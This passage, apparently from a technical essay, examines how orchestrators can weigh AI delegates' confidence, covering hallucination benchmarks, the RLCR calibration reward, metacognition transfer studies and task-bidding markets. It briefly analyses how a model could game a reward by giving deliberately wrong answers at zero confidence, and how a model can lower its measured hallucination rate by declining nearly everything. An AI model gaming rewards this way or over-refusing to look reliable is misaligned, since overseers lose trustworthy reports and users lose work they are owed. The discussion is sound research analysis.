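In this group, the more accurate models guess more. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets 10 more right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. OpenAI's newer models also guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at max effort. Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's November model.

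As with A and B, the choice between these models depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. Suppose a refusal carries a penalty of 1, a wrong answer carries a penalty of *e*, and partial answers count as refusals. Over 100 questions, Fable 5.1's total penalty is about 22*e* + 10 and Carbon's is about 4.6*e* + 37, so Fable does better only if an error is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a refusal. Argon declines even more often, and it does better than Carbon once an error is about five times as bad as a refusal. These differences matter much less if the orchestrator already checks every answer.

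On the previous version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra (max), against 50% and 15% for Argon (high). Their net scores were 43 and 42. With a penalty of 1 for each error, Argon's much greater tendency to decline nearly offset Astra's 13-point lead in accuracy.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

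Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% on the first version of the benchmark to 4% on v1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or erroneous ones. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. A few such questions would matter much more for a model with few real errors, which may explain part of Argon's improvement. Whatever the cause, a rate from one version can't be compared with a rate from the other.

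Part of the link between accuracy and guessing is also arithmetic. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, for a hallucination rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it declined, its rate rises to 67%, because it still gets 20 wrong but now declines only 10. Counting wrong answers avoids this problem. In the table, the more accurate models also give more wrong answers, so the arithmetic isn't the whole explanation.

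A model can know more without guessing more. At max effort on the benchmark's old version, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was 4 points higher. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 9 points above GPT-6 Astra's on v1.1. The ranking of companies also changes. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. A year later, Google's models had the lowest rates and a Claude model had the highest accuracy, so an orchestrator that chose its delegate by the maker's reputation for caution would have been relying on outdated information within a year.

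Models have improved overall. When the test launched in 2025, the leading models' net scores were only slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Carbon scored 54 on a version of the test where models score 2 points lower on average.

The incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticise has weakened only a little. In Artificial Analysis's main index, which combines nine benchmarks, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. HLE-Diamond, the index's other test of general knowledge and reasoning, counts only right answers, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

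These results come from questions a model has to answer from memory. A delegate that can search the web or open the shop's files may find the answer instead of declining. The benchmark also tests only whether a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact, so it provides no evidence that Gemini 4 Argon would have challenged a brief that said the shop stored prices in euros.

### When a low rate comes from declining too much

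A model that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of zero. The rate also doesn't show whether refusals are well chosen or random. Suppose Delegate A tosses a coin to decide whether to decline each task. On average, it gives 42.5 right answers and 7.5 wrong ones and declines 50 tasks. Its hallucination rate falls from 100% to 13%, slightly below Delegate B's 14%, although A still has no self-knowledge.

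The net score exposes the trick, because A scores 70 if it answers everything but only 35 if it tosses the coin. B scores 67. These scores use a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, which is too low for many jobs. With a penalty of 5, A scores 10 if it answers everything and 5 if it tosses the coin, while B scores 51. An orchestrator can recalculate the score with its own penalty if it knows how many questions the model got right, got wrong and declined.

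Something like this may have happened on the first version's leaderboard, where Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. The next lowest was 12%. Judging by its name, MiniCPM5-1B has about a billion parameters, far too few to store most of the specialised facts in the benchmark, so it most likely reached 1% by declining almost every question.

It is harder to say whether Gemini 4 Argon declines too much. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon answers about 12.5 more than Argon, getting 10 more right and about 2.5 more wrong. If the two models had learned the same facts and Carbon simply declined less often, about 80% of those extra answers would be right, and Argon would be declining many questions it could answer well. But Carbon is a stronger model in general and may have learned more facts.

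An orchestrator could settle this for its own delegates by having each one answer past tasks it declined and measuring the share it gets right. Of B's flagged answers, 28% were right. If a delegate got 80% right, it should decline such tasks only when an error is at least five times as bad as a refusal. The test requires one extra attempt for each declined task, and it works only where someone can grade the results.

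Declining too much is less dangerous than guessing, because the orchestrator sees every refusal but misses most errors. But each refusal takes up some of the fallback's capacity. Argon declines about 50 in 100 questions, so a person acting as its fallback would have to answer about half the questions.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues tried to fix the problem at its source by changing the training reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model give an answer and a confidence *q*. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

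*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

which is the usual reward for being right minus the Brier score for that answer. A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1, and a wrong one at 100% loses 1. A wrong answer at 50% confidence loses only 0.25, and a wrong answer at 0% loses nothing.

One might worry that a model would learn to give answers it knows to be wrong, since it can be perfectly calibrated about those. The expected reward shows why it shouldn't. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), as derived earlier. Subtracting this from *p* leaves

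expected reward = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero when the model reports *q* = *p*, so reporting the true chance maximizes the expected reward for any given answer. The expected reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*. It is 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong, 0.25 for one with a 50% chance of being right and 0.81 for one with a 90% chance. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

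Damani and colleagues note that some earlier methods rewarded only calibration, so a model could get the best possible reward by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Adding a reward for right answers fixes this for the Brier score but not for every proper scoring rule. Under log loss, another common one, a model that reports *q* loses −ln *q* when it is right and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is wrong. With honest reporting, the expected reward becomes

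*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

The expected score is 0 for a surely wrong answer, −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0.30 for one with an 80% chance. Whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model scores higher by writing nonsense and reporting 0%. Giving more weight to right answers would lower this threshold but never remove it, because the log penalty has no upper limit and rises so steeply near zero that answers with a very small chance of being right always score worse than nonsense. The method works with any scoring rule whose penalties are bounded, as long as being right has enough weight.

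The RLCR reward also has a simple meaning for an orchestrator. Take the marks that Kalai and colleagues propose and multiply them by 1 − *t*, so that accepting a right answer gains 1 − *t*, accepting a wrong one loses *t* and handing the task back earns 0. Averaged over every threshold, as in the earlier calculation that gave half the Brier score, the payoff is

*q* − *q*²/2 if the answer is right, and −*q*²/2 if it is wrong,

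which is exactly half the RLCR reward. So RLCR trains a delegate to be useful to an orchestrator whose strictness it doesn't know. By 2026 the same formula was also in use for testing models. Artificial Analysis ranks decision models, the cheap judges mentioned earlier, by a score that is the RLCR reward rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and explains it as the same average over thresholds.

### What RLCR achieved

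The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. In one third of the questions, Damani and colleagues removed one of the two paragraphs containing the necessary facts, and in another third they removed both, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier of the same size to judge the conventionally trained model's answers.

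| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, judged by the classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

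RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points and nearly eliminated the calibration error. It also raised AUROC, which matters more because recalibrating the model's confidence scores from outside couldn't have done that.

We can estimate the benefit with Li and Steyvers's formula. If a fallback is right 70% of the time and fails independently, an orchestrator using the RLCR model reaches a combined accuracy of about 73%. The conventionally trained model's confidence doesn't help the orchestrator decide which answers to keep, so the orchestrator should send everything to the fallback, for 70%. With a fallback that is right 50% of the time, accuracy is about 64% with the RLCR model and 63% with the conventionally trained one. The gains are small because an AUROC of 0.69 is far below Delegate B's 0.92.

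The comparison with the classifier bears on whether a model knows its limits better than an outsider does. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model was only slightly better at judging its own answers than the classifier was at judging the other model's, but its lead was much larger on the other datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the RLCR model both answers and judges, so it can use what it computed while answering. But the two judges assessed different models' answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of information that only the answering model has.

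RLCR did less well on maths. After training on 15,000 maths problems, the RLCR model was about as accurate as the conventionally trained one (72.7% against 72.9%), but its AUROC was 0.67, while the outside classifier's was 0.78. The researchers raised the model's AUROC to 0.78 by first training it on 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty, written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. This did not reduce accuracy on maths, but it cut accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because the model lost some of its earlier knowledge.

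Asking a model to think about its uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward used in training. When the conventionally trained model analysed its doubts before giving a confidence on HotpotQA, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without this analysis and 0.03 with it, though the analysis roughly doubled the number of tokens it wrote. An orchestrator therefore can't expect to get most of the benefit by adding an instruction to the brief that asks the model to consider its uncertainty.

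RLCR's calibration error outside HotpotQA is still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. The experiments used one small model and short questions with a known answer. This kind of reward requires grading every answer during training, which is the same difficulty a router faces with long jobs.

RLCR also doesn't teach a model to decline. The model always answers, and the orchestrator has to decide what to do with an answer given at, say, 40% confidence. Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning, a later method, trains models to abstain or to mark individual claims as uncertain. The advantage of leaving the decision to the orchestrator is that it can adjust the threshold to how much harm an error would do and how good the fallback is, which a refusal built in by training can't do.

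RLCR probably penalizes overconfidence too weakly when errors are very harmful. Suppose a wrong payment is 50 times as bad as one the delegate hands back, so the orchestrator should accept only answers that are at least 98% likely to be right. If a delegate reports 99% when its true chance is 95%, the orchestrator would wrongly accept the payment. Under RLCR, that exaggeration lowers the delegate's expected reward of about 0.90 by only 0.04², or 0.0016, so training gives it almost no incentive to be accurate. Log loss would make the penalty about 26 times as large, but it also rewards answers that are certain to be wrong. A designer could instead choose another bounded scoring rule that puts more weight on thresholds near 100%, since the proof by Damani and colleagues also covers such rules.

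## Whether self-knowledge carries over from one domain to another

Suppose Delegate B has spent months answering questions about the shop's code, and its flags have been reliable. The orchestrator now has questions about sales tax and no record of how B handles them. If telling its own right answers from its wrong ones is a single general skill, B's record on code is a good reason to choose it for tax. But the skill may be separate for each subject, in which case the orchestrator has to build a new record for each one.

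### A partly shared ability in people

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people's self-knowledge carries over from one domain to another. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) tested 181 people on four two-choice tasks and found that the ability to judge one's own performance is partly shared across them. They argue that earlier studies may have missed the link by testing too few people or comparing tasks that differed in structure and difficulty.

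Self-knowledge in one domain can be very weakly linked to self-knowledge in another. In *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* (2022), 473 people did two tasks. The correlation between tasks was only 0.16 for how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and 0.52 for how confident they were overall. Part of that difference may arise because overall confidence is easier to measure precisely.

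Someone who is overconfident on one task will probably be overconfident on the next, but how well they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones on one task predicts little about how well they can on another. Overconfidence seems to carry over in language models too, since the thresholds that Moran and Whiting measured tended to stay similar between benchmarks.

### Measuring confidence against skill

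Comparing AUROCs between two tasks can mislead, because the AUROC also depends on how good someone is at each task (*The future of metacognition research*, 2024). Psychologists therefore work out how accurate the person's confidence judgments could have been, given their skill at the task.

When a person decides whether a pattern is old or new, the evidence in their mind follows one bell curve for old patterns and another for new ones. The distance between the curves' peaks, in standard deviations, is *d*′. With a *d*′ of 2 and no bias towards either answer, the person is right 84% of the time, and their confidence would have an AUROC of 0.80 if it used all the evidence behind each answer. With a *d*′ of 1, they are right 69% of the time and the AUROC would be 0.66.

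Suppose a person with a *d*′ of 2 has an AUROC of only 0.66. Someone with a *d*′ of 1 who used the evidence perfectly would have the same AUROC, so the person's meta-*d*′ is 1. The M-ratio is meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′, which is 0.5 here. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects everything that went into the answer. A ratio above 1 means that it also reflects something else, such as a slip the person notices just after pressing the key. Among the 473 people, the correlation between M-ratios on the two tasks was only 0.09.

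Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared the M-ratio with other measures of metacognition and found none clearly better. That finding applies to tasks like these, but most delegated work is different.

### Four models and six kinds of trivia

Cacioli has dropped the M-ratio from the latest version of the study of four small open models described earlier. A model that has to name the county where Henry I was born isn't choosing between two answers, so there is no *d*′ to measure. In earlier versions, Cacioli treated "right" and "wrong" as the two categories, and so calculated *d*′ and meta-*d*′ from the same table of confidence against correctness. The ratio then comes out near 1 almost regardless of the model.

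The replacement is the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H is the entropy of correctness, which measures the orchestrator's uncertainty before it sees a confidence figure, and I is how much seeing the figure reduces that entropy. The version of Delegate B that gets 78 of 100 tasks right flags 25, of which 18 are wrong. The entropy is 0.76 bits before the orchestrator sees the flags and averages 0.44 bits afterwards, so the flags remove 42% of the uncertainty. Delegate A's confidence removes none because it never varies.

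Cacioli also corrected the automatic marking, which had penalised wordy models by rejecting many right answers that sat inside a longer sentence. Mistral's accuracy rises from 42.7% to 56.0% and its AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.79, so its earlier lead over Gemma-2 on the most confident quarter of questions may not hold. However, Llama-3-Instruct still beats Gemma-2 on the half of questions where each is most confident, by 82.8% to 80.1%, despite being less accurate across all questions (58.4% against 62.7%).

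The corrected results by subject, with confidence again taken from token probabilities, are as follows.

| Share of uncertainty removed | Llama-3-Instruct | Mistral | Llama-3-Base | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture | 34.5% | 30.3% | 33.1% | 27.5% |
| Sports | 35.0% | 21.3% | 26.9% | 12.7% |
| Arts and literature | 31.4% | 21.3% | 32.4% | 19.1% |
| History and politics | 24.4% | 19.2% | 29.7% | 14.3% |
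| Geography | 24.1% | 18.4% | 28.4% | 8.4% |
| Science and technology | 14.0% | 14.8% | 25.6% | 7.9% |

Science and technology is the weakest subject for all four models. An orchestrator that had checked Llama-3-Instruct on sports questions would find the model's confidence less than half as informative on science questions.

But an orchestrator choosing between delegates needs to know which one is better, and the ranking carries over fairly well between subjects here. Gemma-2 is last in every subject, and Llama-3-Base is first in four of the six. The ranking held up less well on a second collection, Natural Questions, where Llama-3-Instruct came first and Mistral last. (The paper's abstract puts Gemma-2 last on both collections, but its table contradicts this.) All of these are also short factual questions, so going from sports to science is a much smaller change than going from reading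 code to applying tax law.

The choice of measure matters for anyone who keeps records by subject. In Cacioli (2026), *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Llama-3-Instruct answered the same 3,000 trivia questions with its weights stored in two number formats, one more compressed. Of four subjects, arts and literature had the worst M-ratio in the more compressed format and the best in the other. AUROC ranked the subjects in the same order in both formats, with arts first and science last. An orchestrator that kept M-ratios could have reversed its view of a delegate on arts and literature because the host changed the number format.

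The same paper describes an attempt to improve the model's self-knowledge in science, its weak subject, by training it on 651 science examples chosen to raise its confidence in right answers. The gap in average confidence between right and wrong science answers doubled, but meta-*d*′ didn't improve. A wider gap between the averages helps little if the confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlap as much as before.

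### When a task doesn't name its domain

A trivia question makes its subject obvious, but a brief about a refund page may turn on arithmetic without mentioning it. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested 16 models from eight laboratories on a benchmark with four levels:

- Does the model know how well it does in each of eight domains, such as arithmetic, logic and social reasoning?
- Does that knowledge show when a task needs a domain without naming it?
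- Can the model predict its success on tasks that combine two domains?
- Does it act on what it knows?

Wang measured confidence in five ways, including how many points a model bet on its answer and whether it chose to skip the question.

At the second level, Wang correlated each model's accuracy in a domain with its confidence on about 150 tasks that implicitly required that domain. The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.18 across 11 models. These figures overstate the relationship because Wang averaged the correlations' absolute values, so a model that was more confident where it was weaker would also have scored well. With 150 tasks, chance alone would give an average of about 0.065, and four of the 11 models were close to that or below it.

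At the third level, on 112 tasks covering all pairs of domains, every model was overconfident, with average confidence above 73% and accuracy below 54%. This can mislead an orchestrator even when its delegates are well calibrated on single skills. A delegate that is right 80% of the time on each of two independent parts gets both right only 64% of the time.

For the fourth level, models worked on 597 agent tasks and could go ahead, use a tool or hand over part of the task. Wang counted how often a model went ahead and failed in domains where its accuracy was below its own median. This happened 60.0% of the time with no information and 60.5% when Wang showed the model its scores. Adding an instruction to use the scores lowered the rate to 51.4%. The rate was 14.3% when an outside program read the scores and decided what to hand over.

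Most of that last drop follows from the design, since a model can't fail on work that the program has taken away. The success rate of the whole system is more useful. It rose from 37.3% to 47.5% with a fallback that was right about half the time, even though the model would have got 39% of the handed-over tasks right. Wang also reports that handing over whole domains beat handing over the same number of tasks chosen for having the lowest confidence. But the measure counts only failures in weak domains, which favors a rule that hands over exactly those domains.

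Wang concludes that models know their limits but fail to act on them. The evidence that they know their limits is thin, because the benchmark's main measure of self-knowledge is the gap between a model's accuracy when it has to bet and its accuracy when it doesn't, which ignores how much the model bet. The experiment does show that giving a delegate its track record and hoping it will adjust is a poor plan, so the orchestrator should apply the record itself.

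### Training on some subjects and testing on others

The models in these studies had no special training in judging their own answers. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to do this, using exam questions, school maths and trivia. They asked each model every training question ten times and measured consistency as the share of answers that matched the most common one. They then found how often answers with that consistency were right and trained the model to state that figure. On the exam questions, eight matching answers out of ten might mean only a 35% chance of being right.

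For GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC rose by an average of 0.17 on new questions from the training subjects and by 0.05 on three subjects outside its training. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains came from better confidence estimates.

The researchers also trained a second kind of judgement, in which the model sees two questions and says which one it is more likely to get right. An orchestrator might ask for a confidence figure on every task, or ask which of two tasks should go to a stronger model. The table gives the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on the three new subjects after each kind of training.

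| Test | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training a model to compare questions didn't help it state its confidence, or vice versa. Training on both worked best for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama, joint training improved stated confidence but made comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone. The need for separate training is odd, because both judgements could draw on the same information. These results suggest testing a delegate with the kind of question the orchestrator will ask.

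Calibration carried over less reliably than discrimination. On TruthfulQA, the calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.18 even though the AUROC improved. One likely reason is that the same level of consistency corresponds to different accuracy on different tests. A confidence estimate that is right for exam questions with ten options may be wrong for TruthfulQA questions, which have two.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between more distant domains, from mathematics to obscure facts. They first told a small model, Qwen3-4B, how confident it had to be before answering, and rewarded it accordingly. The threshold had little effect on the model, which declined to answer too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They then had it state its confidence, with a reward equivalent to the one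 in RLCR. They also tested the critic, a second network that learns during training to predict whether the answer will earn the reward.

All the training used maths problems. The table compares the results on 100 very hard maths problems with those on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions.

| | Maths AUROC | Maths calibration error | SimpleQA AUROC | SimpleQA calibration error | SimpleQA accuracy |
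|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 6.2% |
| Trained to state confidence | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 5.8% |
| Critic's estimate | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 3.1% |

Wu and colleagues describe the trained model's calibration on SimpleQA as comparable to that of much larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a modest achievement, because the model is right 6% of the time and could have brought its calibration error to about zero by reporting 6% confidence on every question. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that some self-knowledge carried over. The critic's AUROC was higher still, although its calibration was much worse, so here too discrimination carried over better than calibration.

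It is unclear how much of this is due to the special reward. Ordinary maths training alone raised the maths AUROC to 0.79, and the paper gives no SimpleQA result for that version of the model.

An AUROC of 0.70 does not make this model a useful delegate for factual questions. If its confidence follows the bell curves that Li and Steyvers assume, only about 16% of its answers would be right even among the 10% it is most confident about.

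### What trained confidence follows

These experiments show that training can improve confidence on new subjects, but they don't show what the model has learned. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this by training ten open models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics always differed from the training topics.

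The format lets the researchers read two quantities from the probabilities that a model gives to the options. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the right option. Consistency is how concentrated the probabilities are, wherever they are concentrated. With *M* options that have probabilities *p*ᵢ,

consistency = 1 + (Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)/ln *M*,

which is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one.

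Before training, the models were asked to give their confidence as a number, which had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, confidence was measured with a probe on the models' activations, and the correlation was 0.73. Because the methods differ, the two figures aren't quite comparable, and some of the improvement may come from reading the models' internals. The researchers note, though, that an untrained probe gives meaningless numbers.

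After training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency in arithmetic, but the reverse was true in medicine. When the model was trained and tested on arithmetic, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it was trained and tested on medicine, where the test topics were further from the training topics, they were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Its confidence was often high on medical questions that it reliably got wrong. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, though its actual accuracy was lower on many questions.

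The confidence of models trained on arithmetic switched from following accuracy to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on medicine or academic subjects, so arithmetic itself wasn't the reason for the switch. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the nearest training questions. Models learned to follow consistency early in training, but learned to follow accuracy only later and only on questions close to the training questions.

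Yax and colleagues compare the domain-specific ability to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model's results. It resembles a router's track record stored inside the delegate, and it likewise covers only the kinds of task in that record. The part that carries over to other domains is the model's estimate of how settled its own answer is.

Yax and colleagues provide strong evidence about small models that recall facts without reasoning first, but they didn't test larger models, models that reason before answering, or tasks as long as a coding job.

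### A mistake the model makes every time

Suppose a delegate answers four-option questions that fall into three groups. When it knows the answer, it picks the right option 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. When it has no idea, it picks each option 25% of the time. When it is firmly mistaken, it picks one particular wrong option 97% of the time and the right one 1% of the time.

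Its consistency is 0.88 both when it knows the answer and when it holds a firm mistake, and 0 when it has no idea. If confidence follows consistency, a threshold can identify the guesses, but no threshold can separate knowledge from firm mistakes. The reader in the refund case holds a firm mistake if it always opens the outdated module first.

Suppose the delegate is asked 100 questions about code and 100 about tax. It has no idea about 20 in each set, but it is confidently wrong about three times as many tax questions as code questions.

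| | Code | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 70 | 50 |
| Has no idea | 20 | 20 |
| Holds a firm mistake | 10 | 30 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 54% |
| AUROC of consistency | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy of its consistent answers | 85% | 61% |

The delegate judges its own consistency perfectly in both subjects, yet its AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.62 because consistency predicts correctness less well in the new subject. An orchestrator that saw only the AUROC would wrongly conclude that the delegate's self-knowledge hadn't carried over.

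Calibration also suffers when the domain changes. In the orchestrator's records on code, consistent answers are right 85% of the time. If an error is five times as bad as handing a task back, Chow's rule is to accept only answers that are at least 80% likely to be right, so the orchestrator accepts these. If it relies on the same records for tax, it also accepts consistent answers there, although they are right only 61% of the time and it should hand all those tasks back.

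This account fits most of the evidence. Steyvers and colleagues used consistency to build their training targets, so a question the model got wrong ten times out of ten had the same target as one it got right ten times out of ten. When they skipped looking up how often such answers were right, discrimination was just as good and only calibration got worse. Their training evidently taught the models to report consistency, which exists in every subject, and the gains spread to medicine and law. Wu and colleagues trained on right and wrong answers instead, but the signal that carried over to SimpleQA may have been the same. RLCR also had a much larger calibration error outside the questions it trained on.

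The account may also explain why science was the weakest subject for Cacioli's four models, if small models hold firm mistaken beliefs about science more often than about pop culture, but nobody has tested whether they do. MIRROR's weak transfer results also fit the account, because knowing that you are bad at arithmetic comes from a record of past performance, and Yax and colleagues found that such knowledge applies mainly to questions similar to the ones that produced it.

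Consistency doesn't explain everything. If stated confidence and comparisons both drew on it, training one should have improved the other, but Steyvers and colleagues found that it didn't. A model can apparently have the signal without being able to report it in a given form.

### Getting the same signal by asking again

An orchestrator can measure a delegate's consistency by running the same task several times, even if the delegate has no self-knowledge. This works with any delegate whose answers vary from run to run. On unfamiliar subjects, then, a delegate's confidence, even when well trained, may do little more than predict what repeated runs would show, using less compute.

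In the example, if the orchestrator asks each question twice and flags any disagreement, it catches 75% of the questions on which the delegate can only guess and wrongly flags 6% of those it can answer correctly. With three runs, the figures are 94% and 9%. The firm mistakes go unflagged almost as often as the right answers do.

The cost of this compared with relying on stated confidence depends mostly on the length of the task. A confidence figure adds a few words to an answer the orchestrator is already paying for, while three runs triple the cost. For a short question about the shop's code, the difference may be a few cents. At the prices Mehta measured for software repairs, three runs would cost about $1.90 with GPT-5 and $9.80 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

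Training a delegate to forecast its consistency puts the extra computation at the start. Steyvers and colleagues used up to 4,800 questions with ten answers each, which meant generating up to 48,000 answers in addition to the training itself. An orchestrator that instead asked every question three times would generate 48,000 extra answers over its first 24,000 questions. Training could be worthwhile for a delegate that handles short questions in bulk, but not for one that does a few hundred long jobs before its maker replaces it. Training also requires access to fine-tuning, which repeated runs don't.

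Repeated runs also require the orchestrator to recognise when two answers are the same, which can be difficult. It is easy with lettered options, but for trivia, Steyvers and colleagues needed another language model to group answers that meant the same thing. Two patches can fix the same bug with different code, and two summaries of 30 documents will almost never match word for word.

Neither method finds mistakes that a model makes consistently. A second model might find them if it doesn't make the same ones, though models' judgments of which questions are hard overlap considerably. Otherwise, the orchestrator has to check some answers against outside evidence. It can concentrate on the consistent answers, since the inconsistent ones are already suspect. In the example, 50 consistent answers would contain about 8 errors in code and about 20 in tax, which is usually enough of a difference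 to show that the record from code doesn't apply to tax.

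## Letting delegates bid for tasks on their own estimates

An orchestrator can also let delegates bid for a task. It announces the task, each delegate replies with a price and an estimate of its chance of success, and the orchestrator picks the best offer. This method relies more on the delegates' self-knowledge than any other, because the orchestrator may have no information besides the bids.

Letting delegates bid for tasks is a much older idea than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described how processors in a network could share out work by negotiation. A manager announces a task, contractors bid for tasks that suit them, and the manager picks a bid. *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (1980) calls this "mutual selection", because each side evaluates information from the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the scheme to language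 models, where each model bids its confidence that it can do the task. The guide warns that models often overestimate themselves, so bids should also include the delegate's success rate on similar tasks.

### When a market beats a fixed rule

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simple model to show what bidding could add. The model has two agents, a strong one and a cheaper, weaker one. Each finds out whether it can do the task before bidding. The orchestrator pays only for success, so an agent bids its costs if it can do the task and doesn't bid otherwise. The orchestrator takes the lowest bid.

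Suppose a finished task is worth $5, the strong agent costs $2 per attempt and the weak one costs $0.50. Out of 100 tasks, both agents can do 50, only the strong one can do 25, only the weak one can do 10, and neither can do 15.

| Rule | Tasks done | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the strong agent | 75 | $200 | $175 |
| Always use the weak agent | 60 | $50 | $250 |
| Run both on every task | 85 | $250 | $175 |
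| Market | 85 | $80 | $345 |

The market uses the weak agent on 60 tasks and the strong one on 25, and spends nothing on the 15 that neither can do. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that, under these assumptions, the market never does worse than the other three rules.

All of the market's advantage comes from what the agents know about individual tasks. If each agent knew only its average success rate, it would make the same bid every time. The weak agent would ask for $0.83 per success and the strong one for $2.67, so the weak agent would win every task and the orchestrator would get the same $250 as it would without an auction. Bids also add nothing if they vary only with things the orchestrator can already see, such as whether the task concerns code or tax. Fradkin and Krishnan acknowledge this and note that a bid can be useful even if the agent has only a rough idea of its chances, provided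 some of that information is new to the orchestrator.

The proof also omits an obvious alternative. If the orchestrator can test results, it can try the weak agent first and call the strong one only after a failure. In the example, this costs $130 and leaves $295, achieving nearly half of the market's gain over the best fixed rule without needing either agent to estimate its own ability.

### What six models knew about their chances

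MarketBench tests whether real models have the knowledge the market needs. Fradkin and Krishnan gave six models from 2025 descriptions of 93 software repairs from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports with tests. Before attempting each repair, the model estimated its chance of success and the number of tokens it would use. The prompt included the problem and the test commands but not the code, so the models had less information than the agents Kaddour and colleagues studied, which could read the code first.

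Brier skill compares a model's Brier score with the score it would have got by always reporting its true pass rate. Zero means the two scores are equal, and a negative figure means the model did worse. The fourth column, calculated from the first two, shows the skill each model would have had if it had reported its average confidence every time.

| Model | Average confidence | Pass rate | Brier skill | Skill of a constant report | Tokens used per token forecast |
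|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 0.06 | −0.01 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 0.02 | 0.00 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | −0.11 | −0.10 | 31 |
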